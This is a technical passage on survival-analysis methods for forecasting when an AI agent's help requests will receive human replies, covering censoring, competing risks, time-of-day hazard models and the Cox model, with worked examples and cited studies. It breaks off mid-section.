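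Suppose that 20 of 100 requests get a reply in the first 10 minutes. The agent then withdraws 40 because their recipients have gone offline, and 20 of the other 40 get a reply by the end of the hour. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 1 − 0.80 × 0.50, or 60%. If only 10% of the withdrawn requests would have received a reply within the hour, the correct figure is (20 + 20 + 4)/100, or 44%.

The same error occurs in hospital data when healthier patients go home and disappear from the records. In *Informative Censoring*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied 441 patients with COVID-19 who received plasma from recovered patients. The table compares three estimates of 30-day mortality with the figure from external death records.

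| Method | 30-day mortality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier, with discharge as censoring | 43.1% | 34.9% to 48.5% |
| Censoring weights | 22.8% | 14.6% to 30.2% |
| Assuming that every discharged patient survived | 24.6% | 20.3% to 28.6% |
| Outside death records | 24.0% | 20.0% to 28.3% |

The weights removed most of the error, but simply assuming that discharged patients survived came closer and gave a narrower interval, because almost all of them did. Similarly, if the people an agent works with almost never answer after leaving for the day, counting those requests as unanswered until morning may work better than calculating weights.

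Weights that account for online status have to change during the wait. Lin and colleagues divide the time into steps and estimate the chance of staying under observation in each. The weight is 1 divided by the product of the chances so far. If requests to people who are offline have an 80% chance of staying open through one step and a 50% chance in the next, those still open after both steps have a weight of 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5.

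An agent that always withdraws a request when the person goes offline has no overlap, because it never observes a request to someone offline. It could keep listening for late replies after withdrawing. Otherwise, it can treat the person's departure as a competing ending and forecast the chance of a reply before then.

### Why the log cannot reveal the dependence

A log of how long each request waited and how it ended is not enough to test whether reply times and cut-off times are related. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, using the case of animals exposed to several possible causes of death. The proof assumes that each animal has a potential time of death from each cause, but researchers observe only the earliest, just as a log contains only the shorter of the reply time and the cut-off time.

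Tsiatis showed that for any pattern of observed times and endings, there is a model with independent times that reproduces the pattern exactly. Without urgency labels, the log in the 200-request example would look just like one in which timeouts were unrelated to reply times and the chance of a reply within an hour really was 44%. A good fit is therefore no evidence that censoring is independent, and more data of the same kind does not help.

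In Tsiatis's own example, the chance that one potential time exceeds t₁ and the other exceeds t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

Here t₁ is the reply time in minutes and t₂ is the cut-off time. Setting t₂ to zero gives the true survival function for replies, exp(−0.1t₁), so the chance of a reply within 10 minutes is 63%. The last term pairs long cut-off times with short reply times, so the requests that stay open are those that people answer quickly. Among these, the hazard of a reply at time t is 0.1 + 0.02t instead of 0.1. A calculation that assumes independence adds up this higher hazard and gives an 86% chance of a reply within 10 minutes, even with unlimited data.

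Covariates help only with further assumptions. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which covariates make the true distribution recoverable, but the analyst must assume a particular form for their effect on the event times. Overgaard and Hansen conclude that any check of independent censoring must use information from outside the recorded times and endings. An agent could use late replies, a random sample of requests left open longer, or the code that sets its timeouts.

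### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Without assuming anything about the timed-out requests, we can still put limits on the chance of a reply. The lower limit counts every timeout as a "no". The upper limit assumes that all requests cut off by time t would have had a reply immediately. In the notation of the log, where X is the recorded wait and δ is 1 for a reply,

P(X ≤ t, δ = 1) ≤ P(T ≤ t) ≤ P(X ≤ t).

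Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, credit these limits to Peterson (1976) and note that the data alone cannot give narrower ones.

In the ten-request log, the chance of a reply within 20 minutes is between 50% and 80%, because three requests timed out before then. The range is 40% to 60% at 12 minutes and 30% to 40% at 7 minutes. These ranges do not include the uncertainty from having only ten requests.

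A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If waiting 20 minutes is worthwhile whenever the chance of a reply is at least 40%, the agent should wait. If the threshold is 60%, the agent needs more information about the timed-out requests.

Slud and Rubinstein narrow the range by introducing a ratio ρ, the hazard for requests the agent has already cut off divided by the hazard for those still open. When ρ is 1, this gives the ordinary Kaplan–Meier estimate. When ρ is ½, people would answer the cut-off requests at half the rate of those still open.

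Request 7 shows how the calculation works. It timed out at 15 minutes, and the next reply came at 20, when three requests were open. One got a reply and two did not, so the odds of a reply were 1 to 2. For request 7, the odds are ρ to 2, so its chance of staying unanswered is 2/(2 + ρ). Requests 3 and 5 timed out before earlier replies and need a factor for each of them. Adding the two requests still open after 20 minutes gives

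S(20) = [2 + 2/(2+ρ) + 4/(4+ρ) × 2/(2+ρ) + 6/(6+ρ) × 4/(4+ρ) × 2/(2+ρ)] / 10.

| ρ | Assumption about cut-off requests | Chance of a reply within 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No replies would have come | 50% |
| ½ | Replies would have come at half the rate | 58% |
| 1 | Same rate as open requests | 63% |
| 2 | Replies would have come at twice the rate | 69% |
| Infinite | Replies would have come at once | 80% |

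An agent that is confident ρ lies between ½ and 2 can therefore use a range of 58% to 69%. Slud and Rubinstein found a similar narrowing in data on 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart or circulatory disease. They treated deaths from heart attacks as the event and deaths from strokes or lung clots as censoring. Without assumptions, the limits on survival at 38 months were 35% and 54%. Assuming that ρ was between ½ and 2 narrowed them to 44% and 50%.

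The range assumed for ρ needs supporting evidence. In the example with urgent requests, ρ averages about 10 because people answer urgent requests much faster than routine ones. An analyst who assumed that ρ was between ½ and 2 would get a range of 42% to 48%, which excludes the true value of 61.5%.

### Recent methods for dependent censoring

Methods from 2025 and 2026 either accept a range of answers or add assumptions that allow a single one.

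Willems and colleagues settle for a range for each covariate's effect. They calculate Peterson's limits for each combination of covariates and assume a formula that connects the combinations. An effect is possible only if the formula stays within the limits for every combination, which can make the range much narrower. The method assumes nothing about how event times and censoring times are related.

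*Assessing the robustness of heterogeneous treatment effects in survival analysis* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) gives limits on average survival times. The lower limit is calculated by treating each patient's dropout as the event, and the upper limit by adding the longest average survival after dropout that the researcher considers plausible. In the ten-request log, the average wait, capped at 30 minutes, must lie between 13.5 and 19.5 minutes. If the analyst assumes that the three requests cut off early would have stayed unanswered for at most 10 more minutes on average, the upper limit falls to 16.5. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which assumes independent censoring, is 17.7, so the two assumptions are incompatible in this log.

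To get a single answer, researchers often use a copula, a formula that joins two distributions and specifies how strongly they are related. The analyst might choose one distribution for reply times, another for cut-off times and a copula to connect them. *Bootstrap-Aggregated Method-of-Moments Estimation of the Copula Correlation Parameter for Marginal Survival Inference* (2026) estimates the strength of the relation from the data. It notes that Tsiatis's proof made no assumptions about the distributions' shapes, so assuming shapes can make the relation estimable. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether those shapes are right.

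*Copula based dependent censoring in cure models with covariates* (2026) extends the approach to populations in which some cases never have the event, which would suit a log in which some requests are never answered. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* (2026) leaves both distributions and the copula unspecified and relies on covariates instead, though it states that every such result depends on some restrictions. For an agent, leaving a few requests open longer is likely to be more reliable than choosing a copula, because it replaces an assumption with observations.

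### Requests that become moot

A request can no longer get a useful reply once the agent has found the answer itself or someone else has completed the task. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* explains why treating such competing endings as censoring causes an error in studies of artificial joints. The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored patients are as likely as the rest to have another operation in the future, but patients who have died cannot have one.

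The correct calculation gives the cumulative incidence, which is the chance that a reply arrives by time t and before any competing ending. Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, describe two steps:

1. Calculate a Kaplan–Meier curve A(t) for requests still open, counting both replies and competing endings as events.
2. At each reply time, multiply the share of requests still open just before it by the share of the risk set that got a reply, then add up the results.

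As a formula, with dⱼ replies among nⱼ requests in the risk set at time tⱼ,

F(t) = Σ A(just before tⱼ) × dⱼ/nⱼ, over all reply times tⱼ ≤ t.

Statisticians call this the Aalen–Johansen estimate. To see the difference, suppose requests 3 and 7 in the ten-request log became moot at 5 and 15 minutes instead of timing out.

| Minutes | Ending | Risk set | Open just before | Added to replies | Added to moot |
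|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Reply | 10 | 100% | 10% | |
| 4 | Reply | 9 | 90% | 10% | |
| 5 | Moot | 8 | 80% | | 10% |
| 7 | Reply | 7 | 70% | 10% | |
| 12 | Reply | 5 | 60% | 12% | |
| 15 | Moot | 4 | 48% | | 12% |
| 20 | Reply | 3 | 36% | 12% | |
| Total | | | | 54% | 22% |

The remaining 24% are still open after 20 minutes. Request 5 still counts as an ordinary timeout, so the risk set falls from 7 to 5 between minutes 7 and 12.

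If the agent had treated the moot requests as timeouts, it would have forecast a 63% chance of a reply instead of 54%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate gives request 3 a 54% chance of a reply between minutes 5 and 20, and request 7 a 33% chance between minutes 15 and 20. These requests make up 10% and 12% of the total, so they would have added 10% × 54% + 12% × 33%, or about 9 percentage points, to the forecast.

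The same reasoning shows when the error is small. *Robotic vs. laparoscopic inguinal hernia repair*, which compared two kinds of surgery, reported Kaplan–Meier estimates of complications 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher than the cumulative incidence and attributed almost all of the gap to deaths. But at most 1.9% of patients died, and no complication affected more than about 10%, so deaths could explain only about 0.2 points of the gap.

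*Safety analysis of new medications in clinical trials* recommends a competing-risks analysis when competing events affect more than 10% of cases or are at least as common as the event of interest. The pull requests that people merged without commenting meet both criteria.

An agent can calculate both incidences by adding a count of moot requests to the code for the Kaplan–Meier curve:

```
n = number of requests
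A = 1, reply_by = 0, moot_by = 0

for each wait t with a count, shortest first:
    reply_by = reply_by + A * replies[t]/n
    moot_by = moot_by + A * moot[t]/n
    A = A * (1 - (replies[t] + moot[t])/n)
    store t, A, reply_by, moot_by
    n = n - replies[t] - moot[t] - cut[t]
```

### Which chance an agent needs

*A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three quantities that researchers may want when competing events occur. These quantities give three different forecasts for a 20-minute wait in the modified log.

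| Forecast | Chance | Use |
|---|---|---|
| A reply before the request becomes moot | 54% | Deciding whether asking is worth the person's attention |
| The request closes, by a reply or by becoming moot | 76% | Estimating how long the agent will be held up |
| A reply if no request ever became moot | 63% | Forecasting for a request that will stay relevant |

The 63% rests on the assumption that the requests that became moot would otherwise have had replies at the same rate as the rest. This could be false if people ignore questions they expect will resolve on their own. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* notes that no one can test such an assumption from the data, and that the cumulative incidence avoids it. For a request that cannot become moot, such as one for permission to delete an old file, past requests of the same kind are a better guide to the chance of a reply.

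Even the cumulative incidence can be misleading when the agent's behaviour changes. Young and colleagues imagine a drug that immediately kills every patient through heart disease. It would appear to prevent deaths from prostate cancer, because nobody would live long enough to die of it. Similarly, if an agent became faster at finding its own answers, the share of its requests that got a reply would fall even if people responded as quickly as before. Young and colleagues recommend also reporting the effect on the competing event, which would show why the share fell.

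During the wait, the agent divides each outcome's share of all requests by the share still open. In the modified log, 60% of requests are open after 10 minutes. In the next 10 minutes, 24% of all requests get a reply and 12% become moot. A request still open at 10 minutes therefore has a 40% chance of getting a reply in the next 10, a 20% chance of becoming moot and a 40% chance of staying open. The Kaplan–Meier forecast of a reply in the same period was 47%.

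## How time of day changes the chance of a reply

The forecast for a help request depends on both the time since the agent sent it and the responder's local time. The curves so far have used only the time since sending. A person who hasn't replied after ten minutes may be busy if it is 10:00, but may have gone home if it is 17:10.

Suppose someone answers with a hazard of 0.10 per minute from 9:00 to 17:00 on working days, and 0.001 per minute at all other times. If the agent sends a request at clock time c, the chance of a reply within t minutes is

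1 − exp(−∫ h(u) du), with u running from c to c + t.

The integral is the total hazard over the wait. Since the hazard is constant within each period, this total is the sum, over the periods, of the hazard multiplied by the minutes of the wait that fall in that period.

| Time sent | Total hazard over 30 minutes | Chance of a reply |
|---|---|---|
| 8:45 | 15 × 0.001 + 15 × 0.10 = 1.515 | 78% |
| 10:00 | 30 × 0.10 = 3.000 | 95% |
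| 16:55 | 5 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.001 = 0.525 | 41% |
| 22:00 | 30 × 0.001 = 0.030 | 3% |

The chance that a reply will still come after a silence also depends on the hour. After five minutes without a reply, the 10:00 request has a 92% chance of getting one in the remaining 25 minutes, while the 16:55 request has a 2.5% chance.

Even a low hazard can produce many replies over a long period. The 16 hours from 17:00 to 9:00 add 960 × 0.001 = 0.96 to the total, so 62% of the requests still open at 17:00 would get a reply before 9:00. Few people answer work questions at 3:00, so a realistic model would probably need a lower rate for the small hours than for the evening.

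A single Kaplan–Meier curve for all hours describes none of these requests well, and it can be badly wrong if the agent's timeouts depend on the time of day. Suppose the agent sends 100 requests at 10:00 and 100 at 22:00, and waits 30 minutes for a reply by day but only 10 at night. The true chance of a reply within 30 minutes, averaged over all 200 requests, is 49%. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 91%, because only daytime requests remain in the risk set after minute 10. The same problem arises when urgent requests have short timeouts.

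### Why the hour of sending is not enough

Grouping requests by the hour in which the agent sent them can hide large differences within an hour. In the example, requests sent at random moments between 16:00 and 17:00 have an average chance of 82%, but a request sent at 16:10 has a 95% chance and one sent at 16:55 has half the average, 41%.

Narrower groups would help with a 30-minute forecast, but the hazard changes during the wait, while the hour of sending stays fixed. The proportional hazards model, a common kind of survival regression, multiplies one hazard curve by a constant for each group. No single curve fits these requests, because the hazard falls to a hundredth of its value after 5 minutes for a request sent at 16:55 but after 65 minutes for one sent at 15:55. For a request sent at 8:55, it rises a hundredfold after 5 minutes.

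Mahmud, Chen and Nichols (2013), in *When Will You Answer This?*, tested grouping Twitter questions by the hour they were sent. They gave each group of past replies a constant rate, equal to 1 divided by the average reply time, and used it to predict who would answer within a time limit. They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, penalizing both false alarms and missed replies. For questions from friends, one model for all users scored 0.42, and separate rates for each hour raised this to 0.47. A separate model for each person scored 0.74 without the hour and 0.73 with it.

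This is weak evidence that the hour doesn't matter. Mahmud and colleagues had about 11 past replies per person, too few to divide among 24 hours, and they suggest this as a reason for the small gain. Their model with a constant rate also can't represent a drop in replies when the working day ends. People answered only 490 of the 1,159 questions that strangers had sent them, but Mahmud and colleagues estimated the rates from answered questions alone, so the model forecasts how soon a reply will come if one comes.

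### The discrete-time hazard model

The discrete-time hazard model accounts for changes in the hour during the wait. The analyst divides every wait into short intervals and makes one row of data for each, recording the conditions at that time and whether a reply came. With five-minute intervals, a request that the agent sent at 16:45 on a Thursday and abandoned at 17:10 produces five rows.

| Interval | Minutes since sending | Local hour | Weekday | Holiday | Reply |
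|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:45–16:50 | 0–5 | 16 | Thursday | No | 0 |
| 16:50–16:55 | 5–10 | 16 | Thursday | No | 0 |
| 16:55–17:00 | 10–15 | 16 | Thursday | No | 0 |
| 17:00–17:05 | 15–20 | 17 | Thursday | No | 0 |
| 17:05–17:10 | 20–25 | 17 | Thursday | No | 0 |

If a reply had come at 17:02, the table would have ended at the fourth row, with a 1 in that row's last column. A timed-out request leaves the risk set, so its rows end with no separate label for the timeout. A request still open when the analyst fits the model has rows up to that time.

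Let h be the chance of a reply during an interval, given that none came earlier. The analyst estimates it with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, which works with the logarithm of the odds:

log(h / (1 − h)) = α(time since sending) + β(local hour) + γ(weekday) + δ × holiday.

Each interval since sending has its own α, each hour of the day its own β and each weekday its own γ. One hour and one weekday are the baselines and have coefficients of zero. The holiday column is 1 on holidays and 0 otherwise, and δ is the change in log-odds on a holiday.

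Ordinary regression software can fit this model because of how the likelihood breaks up. A request that timed out after K intervals contributes

(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_K),

and for a request that got its reply in interval K, the last factor is h_K instead. Logistic regression assigns 1 − h to a row labelled 0 and h to a row labelled 1, so the product over all rows is the likelihood of the whole log. If the analyst leaves out hour, weekday and holiday, the fitted h in each interval is the number of replies divided by the number of rows. Multiplying the values of 1 − h then gives a Kaplan–Meier curve for waits grouped into five-minute steps.

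In the example, the chance of a reply in a five-minute interval is 1 − exp(−0.5), or 39.3%, during working hours and 0.5% outside them. The odds are 0.65 and 0.005, so with enough data the β for a working hour would come out 4.86 higher than the β for a night hour. To forecast for a new request, the agent lists the intervals ahead, looks up h for each and multiplies the chances of silence. For a request sent at 16:55 with a 30-minute timeout, there is one interval in working hours and five outside:

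1 − (1 − 0.393) × (1 − 0.005)⁵ = 41%,

which matches the integral. During the wait, the product starts from the current interval. The calculation needs the covariates for future intervals, and time of day is convenient because the agent knows in advance when 17:00 will come. It does not know whether the person will still be online in ten minutes.

The formula adds the effects of hour and day of the week, which can count the same reduction twice. Suppose this person answers at the night rate all weekend. The model must then subtract 4.86 from the weekday value for Saturday morning. For Saturday night it would subtract 4.86 twice, once for the night and once for the weekend, and put the chance of a reply within five minutes at 0.004% instead of 0.5%. Separate hour effects for weekdays and weekends solve the problem. A short log may not have enough data to estimate 24 effects for each, so the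 analyst can merge hours or fit a smooth curve through them, as long as the curve can still drop sharply at the end of the day.

A timeout partway through an interval can also cause errors. If the agent gives up at 17:08, it has watched only the first three minutes of the last five-minute interval. Labelling that row 0 assumes that no reply would have come in the other two minutes. Dropping the row, while keeping the rows of requests that got a reply in those first three minutes, makes the forecast too high, just as dropping early timeouts does. Using one-minute intervals makes either error small.

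Researchers have used the model for other kinds of waiting. In *Survey Experience and Nonresponse in an Online Probability Panel*, Kostadintcheva, Kuha and Sturgis (2025) applied it to 11,976 members of a British survey panel. They counted time in invitations, and their event was the first invitation that a member ignored, so a high hazard meant a low chance of a response. Each invitation had its own α, and predictors such as the number of days since the last invitation could change from one row to the next. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026) fitted the same kind of regression to 84,540 runs in which an AI agent could take a small reward or keep waiting for a larger one. They treated a run as right-censored if the agent reached step 20 without taking the small reward. Their predictors described the experimental conditions and stayed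 fixed during each run. A forecast that depends on the hour needs predictors that change, as in the survey study.

### Counting only working time

A simpler approach is to keep the Kaplan–Meier estimate but measure waits in working minutes. If an agent sends a request at 16:55 on Thursday and gets the answer at 9:10 on Friday, the wait is 975 minutes by the ordinary clock but only 15 working minutes. Requests sent at any hour of the day can then share one curve.

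Counting only working hours ignores any waiting time outside them. A request that the agent sends at 22:00 and abandons at 22:30 has a wait of zero and adds no information to the estimate, while an answer at 22:20 looks instantaneous. The forecast for any wait that begins and ends at night is 0%.

Giving quiet minutes a small weight instead of zero avoids this. In the example, the hazard outside working hours is a hundredth of the hazard within them, so each quiet minute counts as 0.01 adjusted minutes. A 30-minute wait from 16:55 then lasts 5 + 25 × 0.01 = 5.25 adjusted minutes. At a hazard of 0.10 per adjusted minute, the total hazard is 0.525 and the chance of a reply is again 41%.

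*Modeling Response Time in Digital Human Communication* (Navaroli and Smyth, 2015) presents a method of this kind for email. It converts ordinary time into "effective time" according to how active the person usually is at each point in the day and week. On two sets of real email histories, the method predicted response times better than simpler methods that ignored daily and weekly patterns. An agent using this method would also convert each timed-out wait into effective time and record that no reply had come by then.

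*New activity pattern in human interactive dynamics* (2014) describes a more extreme version, based on two years of email from a department of a large European university. Its "proper time" advances by one whenever the person sends a message to anyone. For help requests, this would distinguish absence from neglect, because someone who has sent 20 other messages since the request arrived is probably at their desk and has passed over it. But an agent cannot know at 16:55 how many messages the person will send by 17:25, so it would also have to forecast that number to convert proper time back into minutes.

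Rescaled time needs less data than the interval model because all requests contribute to one curve, but it assumes that requests with the same effective waiting time have the same chance of a reply. A request sent at 16:55 and still open at 9:05 the next morning has waited 5 + 9.6 + 5 = 19.6 effective minutes, so it gets the same forecast as one sent at 10:00 and still open shortly before 10:20. The older request may have a lower chance because it is far down a full inbox, or a higher one because the person is answering the oldest messages first. The interval model can distinguish the two requests because one has been open for 970 minutes and the other for 20. However, it needs enough long waits in the log to estimate the difference, and it discards the exact time of a reply within each interval. An analyst can combine the methods by using effective minutes in place of ordinary minutes for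 the α terms.

### Late messages: fewer replies or only slower ones

In the invented example, sending a request at night delays the reply but never prevents it. A real person might read a message at 23:00, plan to answer in the morning and forget. Studies of human messaging give mixed evidence on this.

Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, analysed 351,532 emails sent in the year to June 2001 at a now-defunct technology company. They looked at the first message of each thread and counted it as answered if any recipient replied. Of the emails sent between noon and 18:00, 7.77% got a reply, compared with 3.63% of those sent between midnight and 6:00. The median reply time, which excludes unanswered emails, was under an hour for emails sent in the morning or afternoon and over seven hours for those sent in the evening or at night.

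Weekends had a similar pattern. The reply rate fell from about 7% to 4%, and the median reply took 13 times as long for emails sent on Sunday and 30 times as long for those sent on Saturday. Most of these replies came after Sunday. If people waited until Monday morning to reply, the ratio of Saturday's delay to Sunday's would be roughly what was observed, since a 9:00 Monday reply to an email sent at noon takes 21 hours if the email was sent on Sunday and 45 hours if it was sent on Saturday.

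The lower reply rates suggest that sending an email late makes a reply less likely as well as slower, but emails sent late may also be of a different kind. Yang and colleagues mention machine-generated bug reports that need no answer, and these may make up a larger share of email at night, when fewer people are writing.

Kooti, Aiello and colleagues (2015) used far more data in *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload*, which covers 16 billion emails to and from about two million Yahoo Mail users. They measured replies between 1.3 million pairs of users and adjusted for time zones. Replies to messages received at night or on weekends were much slower. The reply times come only from answered messages, and every pair had exchanged at least five replies in each direction, so the study doesn't show whether the chance of a reply also fell.

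The clearest comparison comes from a chatbot that sends health messages to mothers in Nigeria over WhatsApp. *Window-Aware Scheduling for Health Messaging under Platform Delivery Constraints* (Adepoju, Omolaiye and colleagues, 2026) compares hours within the same campaign, using 17 broadcasts that the chatbot had sent in batches at different times of day. Mothers were 23 percentage points less likely (95% interval 15 to 31) to read a message within six hours if it went out after 22:00 than if it went out in the morning, but the share who eventually read it did not differ.

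This favours delay over loss, with some reservations. Reading is easier than replying, so the result may not carry over to replies. The order of the batches was undocumented, so mothers in the late batches may have differed from the others, although their earlier reading habits were similar. One campaign accounted for 193 of the 266 night messages, but the difference stayed between 19.5 and 23.8 points whichever campaign was left out.

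An agent can use its own log to test whether people forget requests sent late in the day or just answer them later. It adds the hour of sending to the interval model alongside the current hour. If replies are only delayed, the current hour explains the pattern and the sending-hour term should be close to zero. If people forget the requests, the hazard of a reply the next morning will be lower for them than for new requests. The time since sending can absorb part of this effect, because most requests that are twelve hours old in the morning were sent the previous evening. The test works only if the agent kept listening for replies until morning.

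Daily cycles can also produce very long waits that seem to have another cause. In the Yahoo data, the median reply time was 47 minutes and the mean was 1,157 minutes. *A Poissonian explanation for heavy-tails in e-mail communication* (2009) found that daily and weekly cycles, combined with bursts of activity, could explain the unusually long gaps in people's email. An analyst who sees a long tail of reply times in a log of help requests should therefore account for the time of day before concluding that some people are very slow.

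### Forecasting when someone will be back

Microsoft researchers were using both clocks more than twenty years ago. Horvitz, Koch and colleagues (2002), in *Coordinate*, described two systems that forecast when an office worker would return to their computer. The earlier one, Priorities, logged keyboard, mouse and nearby sounds, and estimated

P(return by t | time away so far, time of day, day of week, calendar status).

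"Time away so far" corresponds to the minutes of silence in a forecast made during the wait. In one afternoon example, a user had just stepped out, and the system predicted with 90% probability that they would return within six minutes. A few weeks of data were enough for useful forecasts about one person. When too few past absences matched the current situation, Priorities widened the category, for example by using a less precise time of day. An agent with a short log could widen its categories in the same way.

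Coordinate, the later system, combined data from several devices and could also forecast when someone would next check their inbox. Neither system predicted replies, so the models did not use unanswered messages. An agent would also need to estimate how likely the person is to answer after returning.

Coordinate also accounted for skipped meetings. One user had attended only 64% of the 659 appointments on their calendar over six months. A model trained on the first 559 correctly predicted attendance for 92 of the last 100, using facts such as the meeting's length and whether the invitation had gone to a mailing list. To forecast the user's return, Coordinate calculated one curve assuming they attended the meeting and another assuming they didn't, then averaged the two, weighted by the chance of attendance.

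The same calculation works for help requests. Suppose the responder has a meeting from 10:00 to 11:00, attends with probability 64%, and answers at a hazard of 0.001 per minute in the meeting and 0.10 otherwise. The chance of a reply to a 10:00 request within 30 minutes is

0.64 × 3% + 0.36 × 95% = 36%.

Averaging the hazards instead would be a mistake. It gives 0.037 per minute and a 67% chance of a reply, because it treats the person as partly available the whole time when they are either in the meeting or at their desk. Ten minutes without a reply also raises the chance that the person is in the meeting from 64% to 83%, and the chance of a reply in the next 20 minutes is then only 17%.

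### Time zones, rotas and calendars

These models depend on knowing the responder's local time. If the agent wrongly assumed that a New York responder was in London, it would forecast a 95% chance of a reply to a request sent at 10:00 London time. It is usually 5:00 in New York then, and the true chance is 3%. The log should store a named time zone rather than a fixed offset, because New York is usually five hours behind London but only four for a few weeks each year, when one place has changed its clocks and the other hasn't. If the person travels, the agent should use the zone they were in at the time of each request.

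The hour alone is a poor predictor of whether a shift worker will reply. An engineer who alternates weekly between 6:00–14:00 and 14:00–22:00 shifts is on duty at 10:00 only every other week. For shift workers, the interval table should have a column for whether the rota puts the person on duty during that interval. As with the urgency label, the analyst should use the rota as it stood when the agent sent the request, not a version corrected later to show who actually worked. With this column, the forecast can also reflect a new rota before new data are available, but habits that drift over months need other methods.

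Calendars raise the same issue, since people add and cancel meetings during the day. The agent needs only the times marked busy or free, which is less intrusive than reading titles and guest lists. The table should record "unknown" for responders who do not share a calendar, because treating them as free would mix people in meetings with people at their desks. Public holidays depend on the responder's country, and a year's log may contain fewer than a dozen. Unless the log covers several years, treating them as Sundays is probably safer than estimating δ separately.

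Asking people for their working hours is easy and avoids having to infer them from when they send email. Some software vendors claim to make this inference, but when Krebber compared email records with interviews, the results contradicted the vendors' claims.

The channel's rules can also limit when requests are delivered. WhatsApp lets a business send free-form messages only within 24 hours of the person's last message. In the Nigerian logs, none of the 35,500 free-form messages sent inside this window failed, and the failure rate jumped by 93 percentage points at exactly 24 hours. Adepoju and colleagues found that 95.6% of the chatbot's 4,869 offers to put a mother in touch with a medical professional had failed, nearly all because the window had closed. An agent's free-form messages on Monday morning would likewise fail to reach anyone who last wrote on Friday. If the agent's log didn't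 record delivery status, these failures would look like people ignoring requests at the start of the week.

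## How responder and urgency change the forecast

Some people answer within minutes and others read their messages twice a day, so the forecast should depend on who receives the request. The simplest way to allow for this is to calculate a separate Kaplan–Meier curve for each person.

Suppose requests 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8 in the ten-request log went to Ana, and the other five went to Ben. Ana replied after 2, 4, 7 and 20 minutes, and one request to her timed out after 10. Ben replied once, after 12 minutes, and the other four requests to him timed out after 5, 15, 30 and 30 minutes.

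Ana's curve gives a 60% chance of a reply within 7 minutes and a 100% chance within 20. Ben's gives no chance before minute 12 and a 25% chance from then until minute 30. Neither curve is usable as a forecast, because Ana's 100% is based on the only request to her that was still open at minute 20, and Ben's 25% is based on a single reply.

The log-rank test checks whether two groups differ by more than chance would explain. At each reply time, it compares who replied with what we would expect if both people had the same hazard. At minute 7, for example, seven requests were open and three of them were Ana's, so with equal hazards the chance that the reply came from her would be 3/7.

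| Reply at (minutes) | Open requests | Ana's share | Expected replies from Ana | Actual replies from Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 5/10 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 4/9 | 0.44 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 3/7 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 12 | 5 | 1/5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 20 | 3 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Total | | | 1.91 | 4 |

Each row also contributes a variance of p(1 − p), where p is Ana's share. The variances add up to 1.12, so the standard deviation is 1.06 and Ana's total is 1.97 standard deviations above expectation. If the two people were equally quick, there would be about a 5% chance of a gap at least this large in either direction. With so few requests, we can check this by counting. There are 252 ways to divide ten requests equally between two people, and 12 of them (4.8%) give a gap at least as large.

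This result is fragile. If request 8 had gone to Ben and request 9 to Ana, the gap would be only 1.03 standard deviations, which chance would produce about 30% of the time. The two curves would also be almost equal at minute 20, at 60% for Ana and 63% for Ben.

A larger log helps, but fitting separate curves takes a lot of data. The test needs about 65 replies in total, with requests split evenly between two people, to have an 80% chance of detecting that one person's hazard is twice the other's. A log of 1,000 requests divided among ten responders, three levels of urgency and four parts of the day averages only about eight requests per group. Comparing every pair of ten equally quick responders at the 5% level would also produce about two false differences, because there are 45 pairs.

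### The Cox model

The Cox model, the standard proportional hazards model, needs less data because it estimates one curve for everyone and a single multiplier for each recorded fact. Its formula is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂).

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which can have any shape. The covariate x₁ is 1 if the request went to Ana and 0 if it went to Ben, and x₂ is 1 for an urgent request and 0 for a routine one. Each exp(β) is a hazard ratio. If Ana's hazard ratio is 2 and the ratio for urgency is 1.5, an urgent request to Ana has three times the hazard of a routine request to Ben at every moment of the wait.

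The model estimates the hazard ratios without knowing the baseline. It takes the replies in order and asks, for each one, how likely it was that this request got the reply and not another open one. Three requests are enough to show the calculation:

| Request | Responder | Wait (minutes) | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ben | 3 | Reply |
| B | Ana | 8 | Reply |
| C | Ben | 10 | Timeout |

Let θ be Ana's hazard ratio. At minute 3 all three requests were open, with weights of 1, θ and 1, so the chance that the reply went to request A was 1/(2 + θ). At minute 8 only B and C were open, and the chance that B got the reply was θ/(1 + θ). The product is the partial likelihood:

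L(θ) = 1/(2 + θ) × θ/(1 + θ).

It is largest when θ is √2, or about 1.41. The timeout adds no factor, but request C counts in both denominators. Only the order of the times matters.

Three requests provide almost no information about θ because the likelihood changes little with θ. It is 0.172 at the best value, 0.167 if the two people are equally quick, and 0.150 if Ana's hazard is three times Ben's. The same method applied to the ten-request log gives Ana a hazard ratio of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 68.

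To make a forecast, the agent also needs the baseline, which rises with each reply by 1 divided by the total weight of the open requests. It rises by 1/3.41 at minute 3 and by 1/2.41 at minute 8. Ben's accumulated hazard is therefore 0.71, and his chance of replying within 8 minutes is 1 − exp(−0.71), or 51%. Ana's accumulated hazard is 1.41 times as large, which gives her a 63% chance.

### What a hazard ratio does to the chance of a reply

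A hazard ratio multiplies the rate of replies, not the chance of one. In terms of the survival function,

S(t) = S₀(t)^(hazard ratio).

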